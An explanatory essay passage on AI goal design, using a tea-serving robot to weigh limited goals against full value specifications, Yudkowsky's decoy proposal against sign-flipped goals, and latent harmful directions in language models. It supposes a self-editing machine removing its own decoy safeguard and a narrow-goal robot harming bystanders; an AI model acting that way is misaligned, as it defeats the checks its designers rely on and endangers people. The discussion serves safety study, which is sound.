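A limited goal is less frightening when reversed. Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring Ann her tea. With the sign reversed, it keeps the tea away from her. That is annoying, and could become dangerous if nobody else gave her anything to drink, but the robot has no reason to find out what she fears, because the reversed goal contains no description of suffering for the planner to pursue.

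This remedy makes the goal easier to read, because an engineer can check one line about tea more thoroughly than a full account of human welfare. But the tea robot is less useful, because it doesn't comfort Ann when her daughter cancels a visit or notice that Ben has stopped eating. A designer could add a rule to call a nurse when someone cries, which would recover some of the benefit and leave most of the judgement to a person.

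A limited goal also leaves out reasons to avoid causing harm in pursuit of it. If a robot's goal covers only tea, nothing in that goal stops it from knocking Ben over when he is in its path, so it needs limits on its speed, strength and permitted actions. These limits are manageable for a small robot. For a machine powerful enough to redesign the world, leaving out most human values could itself be fatal. The designer would be accepting a greater risk of ordinary disaster to reduce the risk of something worse.

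Yudkowsky also considered keeping the full statement and adding a decoy. The goal would define some harmless event, such as printing a particular meaningless code on paper, as the worst possible outcome. If the sign of the whole goal flipped, the machine would print codes instead of tormenting people. Someone trying to extort concessions from the machine would also threaten to print codes.

The decoy fails if the sign changes only in the part of the goal about people. A machine that can edit itself also has a reason to remove the decoy. If the machine stops caring about the code, fewer people will print it as a threat, so removing the decoy serves even the goal that includes it.

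The robot also keeps its knowledge of each resident even if its goal leaves out values, and an intruder could write a new goal that refers to that knowledge.

The idea is even harder to apply to a language model, because the text it learns from is full of both kindness and cruelty. The directions that Nadaf found were already in the model before anyone trained it on bad advice, so its makers would have had to keep them from forming. A model that couldn't represent a cruel person also might not recognise one who was bullying Ann.
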